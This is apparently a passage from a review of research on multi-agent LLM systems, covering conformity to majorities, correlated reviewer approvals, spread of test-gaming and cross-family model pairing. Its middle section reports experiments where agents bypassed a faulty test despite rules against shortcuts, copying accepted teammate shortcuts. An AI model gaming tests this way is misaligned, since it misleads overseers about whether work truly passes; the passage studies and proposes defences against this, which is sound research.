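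The choices of models without a reasoning mode were 2.4 times as far from independent choices as those of reasoning models, and 3.2 times as far with ranked titles, by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The researchers also compared the models with people in a 2006 experiment on music downloads. The models' choices were about nine times as far from independent choices as people's were with counts alone, and four times as far with ranking, though GPT-5 came close to the human figure with ranking. The comparison is rough because the songs and the task differed. No song was the right answer, so the experiment can't show how often following others leads agents to wrong answers.

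### Conforming to a majority

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, August 2026) reports on research in *Science Advances* by Giordano De Marzo and others, in which agents reached a consensus by adopting the popular opinion. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind with two meaningless options and no reward for agreeing.

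A preprint by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, separates the pull of the majority from a model's own preference. It covers nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent sees what all the others currently support and chooses a side. The chance that it chooses opinion A closely follows

*P* = ½ × (1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)])

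where *m* is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, *β* is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards A. Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. When the group is evenly split, the agent chooses A 69% of the time, which reflects its own leaning. When 90% of the group supports B, it chooses A only 8% of the time.

With Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can remain stuck on the opinion its members would not normally choose. In one test, the researchers took a group of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their opinion. The group switched to the other opinion and did not switch back after the researchers removed the added agents. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

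A trial with a few agents may not predict what a larger group will do. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, summarises experiments in which paired agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Some groups settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured. The group size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

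All six leading models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) conformed to a majority, but they almost never adopted a word far in meaning from their own choice. Conformity can also spread correct answers. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 groups and found that exchanging messages improved their accuracy on mathematics questions because agents with the right answer had the most influence. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), however, debate brought only limited gains in accuracy compared with having agents reflect on their answers, and it led to unanimous wrong answers more often.

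### Several endorsements that count as one

Suppose three reviewers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and all three approve a figure that was equally likely to be right or wrong. One approval makes the odds 4 to 1 that the figure is right. If the reviewers worked independently, three approvals raise the odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), a probability of 98.5%.

If the second and third reviewers read the first one's verdict and always repeat it, the odds that the figure is right stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, because the later approvals would have followed the first either way. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that perfectly correlated votes count as one vote.

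Most real agents fall between these extremes, but adding more of them may still achieve little. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which, if agents concentrate their attention on a few others, the group is equivalent to only a limited number of independent opinions, however many agents join.

To count endorsements properly, an operator needs a record of what each agent had read before it approved. If there is no record, the operator could rerun the later agents with the earlier verdicts removed and see which still approve.

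### Accepted work as a precedent

Agents can also follow what others have done, particularly if the system accepted it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions banned shortcuts and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 submissions, most from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

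In one experiment, teams of AI agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Agents broke the rules in 94% of cases when they saw an accepted shortcut, compared with 4% when they saw only legitimate work.

This comparison probably reflects both following and shared error. The teammates used the same model on the same problem, so a problem that led one to break the rules would tend to lead the others to do so too. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted shortcuts the record contained. The table shows how often agents broke the rules.

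| Model | No accepted shortcut | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, one precedent added 52 points, a large effect but much smaller than the 90-point gap in the live teams. The 44% in the first column is probably due to a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, with no teammate's work to follow, 30 of 68 agents broke the rules after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read it.

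Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. This result may not hold for other Claude models, because Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model in the study and Vaid cites other work in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Rejecting the work only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 shortcuts, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a shortcut in the record also broke the rules. The rejected entry still showed them a way past the test. These experiments kept rejected work in the record, and Vaid suggests studying whether deleting it helps.

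Warnings worked better when they came early. After a teammate warned about the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents broke the rules when the shortcut had no label, but 82% did so when the record showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system run hidden tests before labeling any work as accepted.

The influence also carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted shortcut broke the rules on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new session may remove much of the effect.

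### Mixing models from different developers

Jamshidi and colleagues reported in June 2026 a fall in unsupported claims across 500 chains of agents using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and DeepSeek second, with LLaMA third in the longer chains. The fall could therefore have come from LLaMA making fewer unsupported claims, rather than from models by different developers correcting each other's mistakes.

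A separate comparison used the same three models in all six possible orders. Each row of the table shows the two orders that ended with a particular model.

| Last model | Score for unsupported claims (lower is better) | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263, 0.271 | 0.772, 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286, 0.304 | 0.776, 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326, 0.338 | 0.789, 0.791 |

Every chain had the same mixture of models, but the result depended heavily on which one went last. This resembles Barrak's finding that a strong final model could make up for most of a weak start. Position mattered too, since GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 when it went last. No chain used three copies of one model, so the comparison can't show whether mixing developers helped.

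Gorbett and colleagues tested mixing model families more directly by pairing 15 open-weight models within and across families. They used programs that read each model's internal activity to predict whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second type of program, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

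Their formula shows why the benefit is so small. In the example with 100 items, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the number that both models get wrong from 8.1 to 6.7. Replacing the reviewer with one that makes 10 errors instead of 20, while the correlation stays at 0.36, would reduce it to 5.4. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a more accurate reviewer may share more of the upstream model's mistakes, but the correlation would have to rise to about 0.49 to bring the number back up to 6.7.

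A company choosing a model to review another model's work should compare accuracy first, then count shared errors on a sample of its own tasks with known answers. Without known answers, it can still find some shared errors by giving both models a claim and its opposite. If both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they share an error. This test misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.
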